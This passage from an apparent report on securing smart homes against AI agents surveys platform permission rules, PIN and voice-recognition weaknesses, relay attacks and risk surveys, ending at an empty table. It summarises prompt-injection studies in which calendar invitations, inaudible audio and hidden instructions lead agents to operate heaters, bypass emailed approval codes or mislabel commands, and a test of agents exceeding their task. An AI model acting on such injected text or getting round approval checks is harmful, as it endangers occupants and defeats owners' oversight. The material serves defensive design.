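Joint Fabric, another feature of version 1.6, could weaken that separation. It lets several companies' controllers administer one shared fabric, which makes every device on it available to all of them. If an agent's controller were part of a Joint Fabric, a lock that the owner added later would be available to the agent without a separate decision. Joint Fabric may take a while to reach homes. The Alliance announced an earlier method of sharing devices between platforms in November 2024, but matter-smarthome found after the release of version 1.6 that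 no platform was yet synchronizing its fabric with another's.

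## What assistants and outside agents may do on the main home platforms

A hub with full rights over a lock can still block an agent's unlock command. The lock can't distinguish commands an agent sends through the hub from commands sent by the owner's phone, so what the agent may do depends on the platform's own rules.

Published rules show what a company says it permits, but not how strictly it enforces them.

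### Google: commands that need a PIN

Google's *Secondary User Verification* lists the commands to its voice assistant for which a manufacturer must require a PIN if it wants Google's certification:

- Unlocking anything with a lock
- Opening or closing a door, garage door, gate or window
- Disarming an alarm
- Turning a camera on or off
- Rebooting a router, updating its software or controlling its network

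Ovens and heaters are not on the list.

When someone says "unlock the door", Google sends the command to the manufacturer's server, which replies that it needs a PIN. The assistant asks for the PIN and resends the command with it. The server checks the PIN and, after too many wrong attempts, can send the user to the manufacturer's app. It can also adapt to the situation, for example by skipping the PIN when the owner's key fob is near the door.

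For less sensitive commands, such as locking a door or arming an alarm, Google considers a yes-or-no confirmation enough. Manufacturers can add one to most commands, but Google requires it only for changing the temperature settings of an air conditioner in Japan. In Google's example, a user asks for heating and the assistant asks whether to set it to 28 degrees, a number the user never mentioned. A parent who heard "35 degrees" in that question could stop the command. Google doesn't explain the Japanese rule, but METI's advice to require a "double action" for remote commands is a likely reason.

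However, Google's developer policies allow manufacturers of cloud-connected devices to let users opt out of the PIN once they have set it up.

For cooking appliances that get dangerously hot, Google's same policies instead ask for a safety certificate from the manufacturer, such as one from UL, and do not restrict the commands. Google bans some safety-related features outright, including commands that move a passenger vehicle and control of a pool cover from inside the home. The pool rule presumably exists because someone indoors can't see whether anyone is swimming.

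### Gemini

Gemini, Google's language-model assistant, can't unlock a door or complete any security action that needs a PIN, according to Google's help page for the Gemini phone app. Instead, it opens the Google Home app or gives the user a link to it, and the user completes the action there.

Gemini can control heaters, and the page gives "Increase the temperature on my heater" as a sample command. It also describes home controls as "for convenience only" and warns users not to rely on Gemini where a failure to start or stop could hurt someone. A space heater that fails to stop poses that risk. The warning indicates who bears the risk but doesn't block any command.

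By default, Gemini can access every home and device on the user's Google account, including those the user adds later. Someone who connects it when they have only lamps will therefore also give it access to a heater they add next winter.

Google's wording on security devices has changed over time. Willison (2024), in *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, recorded that in November 2024 Google listed gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors as devices on which Gemini couldn't perform some actions. Willison took this as a sign that Google had considered prompt injection "at least a bit". The list didn't include boilers or windows, which the calendar invitations in *Invitation Is All You Need!* got Gemini to operate the following year.

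### Automations from other companies' apps

Google is much stricter about heat when an outside company's app creates an automation. Google's *Blocked actions in automations on iOS* and *Blocked actions in automations on Android* list the same 54 commands that such an automation may not contain.

| What the command controls | Blocked commands | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking and heating appliances | 21 | Turning on an oven, cooktop, heater, boiler or kettle |
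| Doors, garages, gates, windows and alarms | 14 | Unlocking a door, closing a garage, disarming an alarm |
| Baths, showers, faucets and valves | 14 | Filling a bath, opening or closing a valve |
| Other | 5 | Turning off a thermostat, turning on a mower |

Google seems to have considered whether turning each device on or off is more dangerous. An app can't schedule a heater to turn on or a thermostat to turn off, but it can do the reverse. Google blocks apps from both opening and closing valves, which protects a house with sprinklers but also prevents an app from shutting off the water when a sensor detects a leak.

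The list has gaps, though. It blocks turning a thermostat off but not setting it to 35 °C. It also goes by device type, so a smart plug counts as an outlet even if a space heater is plugged into it. Google's policies let it remove a product whose type is misstated, such as a heater presented as a dimmable light, but a smart plug is still correctly labeled as an outlet when its owner plugs a heater into it.

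Google allows slightly more in its own app. Droid Life reported in January 2026 that automations in the app could start a coffee machine, which outside apps may not do. The automations could also arm an alarm but not disarm it, and they couldn't start a smart oven.

### Home MCP

Li (2026), in *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude control your smart home*, reported the launch of Google's connection for outside agents on September 16, 2026. Any agent that supports MCP can use it. Google named Claude, Hermes, the open-source personal agent OpenClaw and its own Antigravity.

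A connected agent can reach every device in the home and its event history, according to Constantin. Early testers used it to summarize footage from several cameras, count loads of laundry and play spoken messages through a speaker. One use was asking what the children did when they got home and receiving the video clips.

Few households can try it yet. Early access is available only in English and only to US subscribers to a $20-a-month plan, who must also create a Google Cloud project and credentials. Google suggests asking the agent to do this setup, so an agent could help configure its own access. A user who finds the steps confusing is unlikely to check them closely.

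Google blocks these agents from unlocking doors and warns in its documentation that connecting one can lead to "unexpected or even undesired" behavior. Constantin mentions no other blocked action. *Google Home opens the door a little too wide* (claudenews, 2026), a commentary on Li's report, describes the ban as covering sensitive actions "like unlocking doors", so Google may block other actions too. Neither Constantin nor the commentary mentions ovens or heaters.

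Whether an agent can turn on a heater depends on which of Google's existing rules Home MCP follows. The rules for Gemini would allow it, but the list for outside apps' automations would not, and it would also bar the agent from starting an oven. Google's policies for apps that use its home interfaces also prohibit putting users' physical safety at risk, and they give "algorithmically adjusting" devices such as thermostats as an example. Read literally, that would cover almost anything an agent does with a thermostat, though Google probably means only adjustments that endanger someone. An owner can test whether an agent is able to turn on a heater by standing next to the heater and asking the agent to do it.

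### Alexa

Amazon's Alexa can unlock a door by voice, but the feature is off until the owner logs in to the app and creates a PIN, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Alexa Voice Unlocking Skill Comes to Schlage Smart Locks*. Schlage (2023) explains that three wrong PINs disable voice unlocking until the owner turns it back on in the app. At that time the feature worked only in the United States.

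Schlage also states that Alexa routines, which are fixed automations, can unlock a door, but it doesn't mention a PIN for them. If none is needed, anyone or anything that can start an unlocking routine can open the door.

Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles* similarly requires a PIN or one-time password before a user can unlock or disarm a car by voice.

For ovens, Alexa's default is stricter than a PIN because someone must press start on the appliance, which an agent can't do even if it learns a PIN. Amazon's *Alexa.Cooking.TemperatureController Interface 3* has the manufacturer state whether Alexa may start the appliance remotely, and the default is no. Under that default, Alexa sends the temperature and cooking mode to the oven and tells the user to press start. Amazon's *Alexa.Cooking.TimeController Interface 3* has the same default for appliances that cook by time.

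Alexa also checks the requested temperature against the oven's range if the manufacturer has supplied that range. Otherwise, the manufacturer's own software has to check the temperature.

### Home Assistant, SmartThings and Apple Home

Home Assistant leaves most of these decisions to the owner, who chooses whether an agent can access everything or only the devices already open to voice assistants. *Mesa-core*, a post on its community forum, warns that the agent "has no idea which devices are safe to touch" and will unlock a door if the prompt leads it to. The post presents a software library that classifies each proposed action as allowed, forbidden or requiring the user's approval, which correspond to the three permission tiers.

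In the developer's test, a server with this library blocked every action on off-limits devices, while servers without it blocked 10 to 16 percent. The comparison favors the library because the other servers had no list of off-limits devices to enforce. Still, the results suggest that owners can't count on the model to refuse such actions by itself.

Users can connect Claude and ChatGPT to Homey, another home platform, by entering a web address and logging in. Homey hasn't tested other agents but expects them to work.

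There is less evidence on Samsung's SmartThings, and it is older. In *Schlage Connect and Alexa*, a thread on the SmartThings community forum, owners describe unlocking through Alexa with a PIN. That rule covers commands sent through Alexa, but an agent can bypass Alexa by sending commands to SmartThings directly, as SAGE did.

Apple Home was the most closed of these platforms, at least around the time of iOS 18, when other companies' controllers could not get any rights on Apple's fabric.

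### Arming at the appliance

Oven makers also require someone to enable remote control on the oven itself, whichever platform sends the command. Thermador's *Amazon Alexa* lists activating remote start on the oven as the first setup step for ovens that use the Home Connect app. On an Electrolux oven, the user taps a Wi-Fi icon on the control panel, which Electrolux says is for safety and to comply with regulations. If nobody has enabled remote control on a Whirlpool oven, Alexa replies that the oven "isn't set to remote control". Whirlpool's *The oven isn’t set to remote control* adds that Alexa is subject to the same safety restrictions as the company's phone app.

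The reason predates AI agents. Digital Trends reported in 2018 that manufacturers feared people would preheat an oven from work after leaving a sweater in it.

Arming protects against an agent starting a cold oven that nobody has prepared, but it offers less protection once the oven is on. Electrolux says users can always control a running oven through Alexa, so an agent with the same access could raise the temperature without anyone touching the panel. UL 858 also lets an oven stay armed after someone opens the door, so a household that uses remote start every day may have an oven that an agent can start at almost any time.

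### Is entry guarded more strictly than heat?

Google's documents show that it restricts spoken commands for entering a home more than those for heating it. Manufacturers must require a PIN to open a garage but need no confirmation to turn on a heater, and Gemini refuses commands for the front door but accepts them for the heater. Cameras are only partly protected, because the PIN stops someone from switching one off but an agent on Home MCP can still watch the footage.

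This pattern doesn't hold for automations. Google blocks more heating and cooking commands than entry commands, and its list of blocked commands doesn't include cameras. By default, Alexa requires a button press for ovens, which is also harder for an agent to get past than the PIN it uses for doors.

Part of the explanation may be that a PIN can stop an impostor, such as a stranger shouting through a window, but doesn't help an owner who has forgotten there is a sweater in the oven. Product standards also already cover ovens, so platforms have less reason to add their own checks. Permission to unlock a door doesn't seem to depend on competence. Google lets children under 13 unlock the front door when they get home from school, according to CE Pro's *Google Adds Granular Home Access Controls in Latest Google Home App Update*. A child is probably worse than Claude at following instructions,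 but has their own account and is standing at the door.

Whether someone is likely to be present explains more of Google's rules than the type of hazard does. Google allows spoken requests for heat, apparently assuming that the speaker wants it now and can notice if something goes wrong. It blocks automations from sending the same command later, when nobody may be there. Google doesn't state this reasoning, but if this is why the rules differ, agents belong under the automation rules, because an agent can turn on a heater at 3 a.m. in response to a request from the previous afternoon. Portable heaters are the weakest point, since Gemini can turn them on and they often lack the arming step that protects ovens.

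| Route | Unlocking a door | Alarms and cameras | Ovens and heaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, voice commands | PIN, with a possible opt-out | PIN to disarm an alarm or switch a camera | No check required, except for air conditioners in Japan |
| Google, Gemini app | Blocked | Blocked if the action needs a PIN | Heaters allowed |
| Google, automations from outside apps | Blocked | Arming and disarming blocked | Turning on blocked |
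| Google, Home MCP | Blocked | Agent can view footage | Unclear |
| Alexa | PIN, off by default | PIN to disarm a car | Button press at the oven by default |
| Home Assistant | Owner decides | Owner decides | Owner decides |
| SmartThings | PIN through Alexa | – | – |
| Apple Home, around iOS 18 | No rights for outside controllers | No rights for outside controllers | No rights for outside controllers |

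## Attack tests of PINs, voice recognition and presence checks

Before a system opens a door or disarms an alarm, it should establish who is asking, whether that person is present and whether they mean to give the command. Voice recognition and a presence check can both succeed when the speaker doesn't intend a command. For example, an owner at home near a smart speaker might tell a friend on the phone to "unlock the door when you get there."

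Researchers usually test these checks by trying to get past them. A successful attack shows that one product or model failed under laboratory conditions, but not how often anyone tries it on a real house, where most burglars probably still find it easier to break in through a window.

| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken PIN | Someone or something supplied the right number | Who supplied it, and from where |
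| Voice recognition | The sound resembles the owner's voice | Whether the owner is speaking or it is a copy |
| Face or fingerprint on a phone | An enrolled person unlocked the phone | Whether they read the request |
| Bluetooth proximity | The phone and the lock can exchange messages | How far away the phone is |
| Ultra-wideband proximity | The phone is within a measured distance | Whether its owner wants the door open |
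| Location | Where a phone or tag last appeared to be | Whether the report is right, and who has the phone |
| Key fob near the door | The fob is nearby | Who has it, and on which side of the door |

A manufacturer that skips Google's PIN whenever the fob is near would never ask anyone for the PIN in a house where the fob hangs in the hallway.

### One challenge and response

Google publishes the messages behind a spoken request to unlock a door:

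1. The assistant sends an unlock command to the manufacturer's server.
2. The server returns the error "challengeNeeded" with the type "pinNeeded", and the door stays locked.
3. The assistant asks, "Can I have your security code?"
4. The user gives the number, and the assistant sends the same command again with the number attached.
5. If the number is wrong, the server returns another error and the assistant asks again. If it is right, the server unlocks the door and reports that the lock is open and not jammed.

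The question in step 3 doesn't repeat the command. If someone asks for the gate and the assistant hears "garage", they could give the PIN without noticing the mistake, because both commands require a PIN.

In the yes-or-no version, the repeated command carries only the value "true" instead of a number, so any software that can write that value can answer the question.

### The PIN setting on Matter locks

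The RequirePINForRemoteOperation setting makes a Matter lock require a PIN in remote commands. According to Matter.js, the lock must check any PIN that a command contains even when the setting is off.

The setting exists only on locks whose makers chose to support PINs in remote commands. Nuki doesn't support it, according to a reply in *Open using Flic Twist over Matter*, a thread on the lock maker's developer forum, which adds that Matter doesn't specify how the PIN gets into the lock. The platform also has to be able to send the PIN. In *PIN support in Matter*, a Homey user asks the company to add this because some locks require a PIN from a hub.

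The setting requires a PIN for locking as well as unlocking, so an owner who only wants the agent to lock up at night would have to give it a PIN that also opens the door. If the lock supports schedules, the owner could give the agent a PIN that works only between 10 and 11 p.m., but the agent could still unlock the door during that hour.

Even the Matter mode that blocks all remote locking and unlocking doesn't apply to a manufacturer's own connection outside Matter, so an agent that uses the manufacturer's app might still unlock the door.

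### Copied voices

Voice recognition compares a sound with recordings of the owner. In the 1990s, researchers fooled early systems by playing back a recording, according to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025), which covers 86 studies. Kamel and colleagues consider synthetic voices a more practical threat than subtly altered audio, which often fails when an attacker plays it through a loudspeaker.

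In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers, using three open-source systems and 20 minutes of speech from each person. The speaker-recognition model accepted 43, 56 and 83 percent of the clones from the three systems. Its threshold was strict by ordinary standards, letting through only about 1 in 10,000 attempts by other people.

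Hong and colleagues conclude that voice cloning can easily defeat commercial systems, but they tested a model they had trained themselves. Their results are a reason to distrust voice recognition on a front door, but they don't show how often a particular smart speaker would fail.

A detector for synthetic speech is much less reliable against cloning systems that are new to it. The best detector in the study had an error rate of 0.83 percent on familiar systems and 24.84 percent on eight new ones. At the higher rate, it would miss about a quarter of the fakes and reject about a quarter of the real voices. Detectors used at home also have to cope with background noise, such as a kitchen extractor fan. In the study, noise raised the error rate on familiar systems to 16.24 percent, but training with noisy recordings reduced it to 2.55 percent.

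### Commands that people can't hear

An attacker may not need the owner's voice if the agent acts on anything its microphone picks up. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) mixed hidden commands into users' ordinary speech and played the result to 11 audio models with simulated tools. The commands were inaudible, distorted or hard for the user to understand.

On average, the models followed the hidden command 49 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, 69 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the lowest, 27 percent. Flash-Lite wasn't necessarily safer, because it also carried out only 42 percent of ordinary requests correctly, compared with 93 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A model that understands speech better seems more likely to follow an attacker's commands as well as the user's.

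The researchers then tested a commercial AI phone with 20 volunteers from their laboratory. Inaudible commands succeeded about 60 percent of the time, and the volunteers rarely noticed them. In a separate test from half a meter away, the average success rate across all types of command fell from 69 percent when the sound came from straight ahead to 28 percent when it came from the side.

Liu and colleagues also built a defense that separates overlapping voices and blocks commands from a second speaker. It raised false alarms on at most 1.5 percent of requests in traffic, stations, buses and parks, but on 14 percent in a cafeteria and 35 percent in a meeting where several people were talking, which is probably the tested setting most like a family dinner.

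A spoken PIN works better here because the attacker would need to know it, and people in the room would hear the assistant ask for a security code that nobody had a reason to give.

### Phones and fobs that seem to be near

Many cars and some locks open when they can exchange messages with the owner's phone or fob. A relay carries those messages over a longer distance, so the phone seems to be at the door when it isn't. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the relay passes the messages on without having to read them.

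Checks that a fob or phone is nearby have long been vulnerable. *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (2025) describes an early experiment in which researchers opened and started ten car models from eight manufacturers with the fob up to 50 meters away. In 2022 the security company NCC Group unlocked and operated a Tesla Model 3 with the owner's phone about 25 meters away, outside Bluetooth range. *Analog Physical-Layer Relay Attacks with Application to Bluetooth and Phase-Based Ranging* (2022) reports opening one car and one smart lock with the phone more than 65 meters away.

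NCC Group also opened a Kevo home lock. Kevo's app turned off touch-to-unlock once the phone had been still for 30 seconds, which protects an owner who is asleep with the phone on the nightstand but not one who is walking around a supermarket. NCC Group advised owners to disable unlocking that needs no explicit approval.

Ultra-wideband radio counters relay attacks by measuring how long a reply takes, because a relay can't make the signal travel faster than light. The signal travels about 30 centimeters in a nanosecond, so the round trip to a phone 65 meters away takes at least 430 nanoseconds longer than the round trip to a phone at the door. Some contactless payment cards and radio chips use the same principle, called distance bounding, according to *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026).

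One attack has made commercial ultra-wideband (UWB) chips report too short a distance. In *Resilient Random Time-hopping Reply against Distance Attacks in UWB Ranging*, Gou, Yu and Wu (2024) cut the attack's success rate to below 0.01 percent by varying the delay before each reply in a way only the genuine devices could predict.

Software errors can also defeat a presence check that measures distance accurately. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) reports a test in which a car with ultra-wideband unlocked after its owner had left, because it kept using an old distance when new measurements failed. A lock should treat a failed measurement as "not near", just as a heater should switch off when its temperature sensor breaks.

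Location reports are weaker evidence than either radio check. *A Relay a Day Keeps the AirTag Away* (2026) describes how researchers relayed an AirTag's signals to put false positions into Apple's Find My network. An agent that disarms the alarm because the owner's keys appear to be home could be acting on a false position.

### Aliro

Aliro is a common standard for using a phone or watch as a key. Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Introducing Aliro 1.0* (2026) announced it on February 26, with support from Apple, Google and Samsung. It offers three ways to open a door:

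- **Tap:** the user holds the phone to the lock.
- **Bluetooth:** the user starts the unlocking from farther away.
- **Bluetooth with ultra-wideband:** the door opens hands-free as the user approaches.

Tapping a phone or card on the reader is the best evidence that someone wants the door open now. Hands-free entry shows only that the phone has come close, which also happens when its owner takes out the trash. Tapping is also vulnerable to relay attacks. In the 2025 car study, a relay attack also opened the car using an NFC card that wasn't at the reader.

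Aliro has an advantage over a PIN if an agent can read the lock's settings. The lock stores only public keys, and according to Matter.js, having one doesn't let anyone operate the lock. The matching private key stays on the phone, so the owner can't absentmindedly paste it into a chat as they could a PIN.

But Aliro checks a phone at the door, so it doesn't check unlock commands that an agent sends through the hub. An owner could turn off remote unlocking and let people in by phone. An agent with full rights over the lock could still clear the Aliro configuration and stop everyone's phone from opening the lock. Matter forbids administrators from doing this without the user's explicit permission, but the lock has no obvious way to tell whether the user gave it.

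### When the agent can answer

Once the owner has saved the PIN in the agent's memory, the agent can complete the exchange in Google's example without human input, and the server's records would look the same as if the owner had typed the PIN.

A fresh code for each command doesn't help if the agent can read the message that contains it. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) used hidden instructions to make agents bypass an emailed code protecting a spending limit. The attack succeeded at least once in 50 runs against 7 of 10 recent models.

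They also proved that no approval procedure is secure if the person can reach the service only through a computer the agent controls. The agent can copy or alter whatever the person types, so the service can't tell the agent from the person. The person therefore needs a trusted device that the agent can't access. The prototype uses a phone app or a hardware wallet, a small device that stores cryptographic keys.

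The proof assumes that an agent can't press physical buttons. This assumption is less safe in a home, because people can buy small connected motors that press switches for them.

### Approval over a separate channel

For a front door, approval outside the agent's reach could work like this:

1. The agent asks the hub to unlock the door, and the hub holds the command.
2. The hub writes a message from the command itself, such as "Unlock front door for 30 seconds", and sends it to the owner's phone.
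3. The owner approves with a face or fingerprint, and the phone signs that exact command.
4. The hub carries out the stored command once, if the approval arrives in time.

The wording in step 2 matters because an agent could describe unlocking the door for an hour as "letting the courier in". Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested this in *Approve What, Exactly?* with emails, payments and other office tasks, using 15 language models in place of human approvers. The models caught 30 percent of attacks when they read the agent's own description, and 98 percent when trusted code wrote the description from the actual command. They also refused 16 percent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

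No people took part in the tests, so the results don't show how many owners would catch a bad command, and people can get into the habit of approving everything. Attacks that sent a simulated person many approval requests still worked 45 to 60 percent of the time, so a hub should limit how often an agent can ask for approval.

Kodathala and colleagues found no measurable benefit from a second device over a trusted prompt on the agent's own computer. Such a prompt is enough as long as the agent can't tamper with it. This is compatible with the proof by Breckenridge and colleagues, which covers an agent that has taken over the whole machine. In a home, approval on the owner's phone is therefore a good check on an agent running elsewhere, but a poor one if the agent can tap the phone's screen.

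### Disabled users, guests and emergencies

Requiring approval through a separate channel is hardest on people who rely on an agent because they can't easily use a phone. Someone with limited hand movement may use voice control to let a caregiver in from bed. If the agent also operates their phone, it can approve its own requests, but if it doesn't, they may be unable to approve anything. A large bedside button, wired to the lock and out of the agent's control, would suit this person better.

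Guests often have neither an account nor an enrolled phone. *Why Smart Speakers Need an Interaction Redesign After Adding LLMs* cites a 2019 survey of 116 smart-speaker users, who rarely used multi-user features. It also cites 2021 interviews with 19 people, which found that housemates and guests often used the speaker without the owner's explicit permission. Requiring the owner's approval each time would be safe but tiresome during a week-long visit.

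A keypad code is simpler. Matter locks can support codes that work only at certain times, such as Tuesday mornings for a cleaner, or that expire a set number of minutes after first use. Aliro leaves secure key sharing to a later version.

In an emergency, the owner may be unconscious, on a plane or without a working phone, but a neighbor with a key can let the paramedics in without anyone's approval. A keypad code is a weaker backup because an agent that keeps sending wrong PINs could trigger the lock's shutdown and make a neighbor with the right code wait more than four minutes.

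## Surveys and expert ratings of which device actions are risky

Few people would use an agent that had to ask for a PIN or the owner's approval before every command, so designers have to decide which commands are dangerous enough to need this check. Because accident figures for individual commands are scarce, most permission tiers are based on people's judgments of risk.

Researchers ask experts or ordinary users how much a device action worries them, or whom they would allow to perform it. The answers show how people rank actions and where they disagree, but many respondents have never owned the device and are only imagining it.

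### Grouping functions by risk

SmartThings apps get access to a device through capabilities, each of which covers several related functions. An app that locks the doors at 9 p.m. needs the "lock" capability, which also lets it unlock them. Rahmati, Fernandes and colleagues (2018) proposed Tyche, a system that groups functions by risk instead. An app requests low, medium or high access to a type of device, and each level includes the ones below it. The locking app would request medium access, which covers locking but not unlocking.

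Asking users about every function separately would be more precise, but Rahmati and colleagues expected people to tire of the questions and answer carelessly.

Three researchers who specialized in connected-device security rated all 146 functions that SmartThings offered across 61 types of device. A clustering procedure then divided the functions' average scores into three ranges.

The team also recruited 400 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person rated half of the functions on a five-point scale from "not concerned" to "would not allow". One group saw only a short description of each function, such as "turn on connected devices". The other group also saw an example of misuse, such as leaving a space heater on long enough to start a fire. The team removed people who seemed to be answering at random, such as those who reported a negative family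 size, which left 210 participants.

| Raters | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 experts | 62 | 58 | 26 | – |
| 94 users shown a misuse example | 20 | 57 | 69 | 0.75 |
| 116 users shown only a description | 19 | 45 | 82 | 0.60 |

*Making smart homes safer* (2018), a one-page summary from the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, concludes that users' perception of risk "closely matches" the experts' assessments. That is reasonable for the order of the functions but not for the level of concern. A correlation would stay the same if every user added a point to every rating. Even the users who had seen misuse examples put 69 functions in the high group, at least 43 of which the experts did not consider high-risk. Part of the gap comes from the clustering, which started the high group at 2.6 for these users and 2.84 for the experts.

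The experts' shorter list is the better starting point for tiers, because a household that had to confirm 69 kinds of command would soon stop reading the prompts. But the panel had only three experts, all security specialists. They would naturally focus on attackers and might overlook other hazards, such as closing a water valve that also feeds the fire sprinklers.

Some of the ratings are surprising. Reading whether a door is locked was in the high-risk group along with unlocking it, while locking it was rated medium risk. The example of misuse for reading the lock status was an app that publishes when the door is unlocked. Turning a switch off was rated as risky as turning it on, because the switch might power a refrigerator or life-support equipment.

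### Three rewritten apps

Outsiders could not modify SmartThings, so Rahmati and colleagues put the check in the apps. The developer adds a line with the risk level before each request for access. A tool then rewrites the app so that a small program looks up every device command in a table of risk levels and blocks any command above the requested level. When someone installs the app, their phone displays the requested levels.

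They converted three apps:

- LockDown locks the doors at a set time. It lost access to unlocking and to the lock's status.
- SmokeProtector sounds a siren when it receives a smoke alert. It could no longer turn the siren off.
- EnergySaver turns devices off when the home uses too much power. It kept all its access, because "on" and "off" were both high-risk.

Access to high-risk functions fell by 60 percent, from five of the functions listed for the three apps to two. This is a small sample. All three apps could still do their main job, but LockDown could no longer check whether the door had locked.

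Tyche's risk table could also sit between an agent and the home platform, with less reason to keep only three levels for each device. Rahmati and colleagues grouped functions to spare users from decisions, but an agent's developer can set a separate tier for each function once, without asking users. This would solve EnergySaver's problem, because the developer could allow "off" and withhold "on".

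### Who is asking

Tyche gives an app the same rights whoever is using it. *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (He, Golla and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 425 people in the United States on how access should depend on the user. Each participant was given one of 22 functions and asked whether a spouse, a teenager, a child of eight, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbor should be able to use it always, sometimes or never. About 19 people judged each function, so the percentages for single functions are rough.

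Answers varied widely between actions on the same device. Averaged over the six relationships, 33 percent of respondents would never let the other person play music through a voice assistant, but 60 percent would never let them order goods through it. With a connected lock, 77 percent would never let the other person delete the activity log. Even for a spouse, only 68 percent would always allow the deletion.

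Relationships mattered at least as much. On average across all functions, 94 percent of respondents would always give a spouse access, compared with 18 percent for a visiting relative, 10 percent for a babysitter, 8 percent for the child and under 1 percent for a neighbor. Respondents were more willing to show live video to the babysitter, who needs it to look after the child, than to the relative. Thirty-three percent would never show it to the babysitter, compared with 57 percent for the relative.

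The answers again depended on context. The user's age mattered to 78 percent of participants on average, and the camera's location mattered to 81 percent of those asked about live video. About 44 percent cared who else was nearby. Some of them would allow more when they were home because they could supervise, while others would allow less because the user could ask them instead.

He et al. also asked what would happen if the system wrongly allowed or blocked access. When participants would never give a neighbor access, they called accidental access a major inconvenience in 64 percent of answers. Wrongly blocking someone could be just as bad. Participants who had intended to let someone see whether the door was locked called a wrongful block a major inconvenience in 64 percent of answers, often because they imagined being locked out.

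The study didn't cover ovens or heaters. The closest function was setting rules for a robotic lawn mower, and 71 percent of respondents who would never let the child do this said that accidentally allowing it would be a major inconvenience.

These results matter for agents because an agent often uses the owner's account on behalf of whoever is speaking. If an eight-year-old asks it to start the mower, the platform treats the request as the owner's. A permission tier therefore has to depend on who asked. When the agent can't identify the speaker, it should apply the rule for the least trusted person who might be in the room.

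### What people would let an AI agent do

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults how much of a task they would want an AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). Household tasks averaged 2.09, compared with 2.40 for travel and 1.51 for emotional support. The household average is hard to use for setting permission tiers because it combines adjusting the heating and checking for gas leaks with finding recipes and films. About 58 people saw each task, which the researchers considered too few to compare individual tasks.

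They conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. Their analysis of written answers supports this less strongly than the phrase implies. People wanted the AI to carry out the task in 48 percent of the answers, and explicitly asked to review, approve or override its work in only 9 percent. Some may have assumed they could approve the work, since the question was only about how the AI should do the task.

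People also want control for reasons unrelated to danger. In *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026), 126 drivers, mostly in Germany, rated how independently a car's assistant should act. Most functions scored between 1 and 2, where the assistant makes suggestions or waits for approval. Ambient lighting scored 2.48, overtaking 1.48 and starting a movie 0.53. Overtaking is surely more dangerous than starting a movie, so some of these ratings probably reflect drivers' wish to choose their own movie.

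*Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026) studied robotic furniture for older people. Participants often wanted to confirm before a drawer closed or the furniture moved, but they welcomed unprompted help when their hands were full.

People also rarely agree on what data an assistant may access. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarizes a survey in which 203 US adults set data permissions for a future assistant's tasks, including home security. Few requests got a unanimous yes or no, and the same person would share their location for one purpose but not another.

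Risky functions can even be popular with consumers. *New study highlights consumer segments most likely to pay*, from the market research firm Parks Associates, lists unlocking the front door by facial recognition among the top-rated features of an AI assistant for the home. Tyche's experts put unlocking in their highest-risk group.

### When people say "ask me first"

People who say they want to confirm an agent's actions may still refuse few of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 35 people wrote standing rules for an agent, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules.

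The agent then worked through a simulated day in which seven of its actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The "ask" rules produced 199 prompts about these actions, and people approved 133 (67 percent). A group that wrote no rules and decided on every action separately approved 40 percent. The two groups didn't see exactly the same prompts, and none of the tasks involved a connected device, so the difference may not carry over to ovens and locks. Still, a designer who lets users confirm an action that was barred, because survey respondents answered "ask me", should expect them to approve many bad commands.

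Non-experts may also misjudge rare hazards. In the Tyche study, one sentence about possible misuse brought users' ratings closer to the experts' and cut the number of high-risk functions from 82 to 69. People who have never heard of carbon monoxide building up in a closed room can't account for it when they rate a fan. Preferences are good evidence about annoyance, privacy and trust within a household, but hazards such as fire, gas and scalding need the engineering analysis described earlier.

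### Six criteria for a tier

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) suggests that users sort an agent's tasks into tiers by criteria such as how sensitive the data is, how large the consequences are and whether they can be reversed. Sorting tasks that involve connected devices requires a few more criteria.

Severity refers to the worst outcome that could plausibly follow from an action, even if the usual outcome is harmless. Reversibility has to describe the action's consequence, since relocking a door doesn't remove an intruder who has already entered.

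Whether an alert would help depends on how quickly the harm happens. A phone message may arrive in time to limit a leak, but it won't help a child under a closing garage door. People also have to be able to notice the problem. They can smell a burning oven, but a house with its burglar alarm disarmed looks and sounds normal.

The person who approves a command may not be the person it harms. An owner at work can approve turning on a heater that endangers an infant at home. Preference surveys may not capture this kind of risk well. In Wheeler and colleagues' data, how much a task affected other people's well-being didn't predict how much of it respondents would delegate, after adjustment for trust and other factors.

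Doing nothing can also cause harm. In *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025), one child gave forgetting to lock the doors and forgetting to turn off the stove as examples of safety risks for an AI to catch. An agent that isn't allowed to control locks or stoves couldn't correct either mistake.

A designer can combine the criteria in two steps. If a mistaken command would do little harm, or much less harm than a delay, the agent can act unattended. Otherwise, confirmation makes sense if a person looking at a prompt could tell a good command from a bad one. If they couldn't, the agent shouldn't be able to send the command.

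### A worked proposal

The table below applies these steps to 13 actions. It is a proposal, not a summary of any standard or platform's rules, and its numbers are starting points for a household to adjust.

| Action | Tier | Allowed range | Conditions | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
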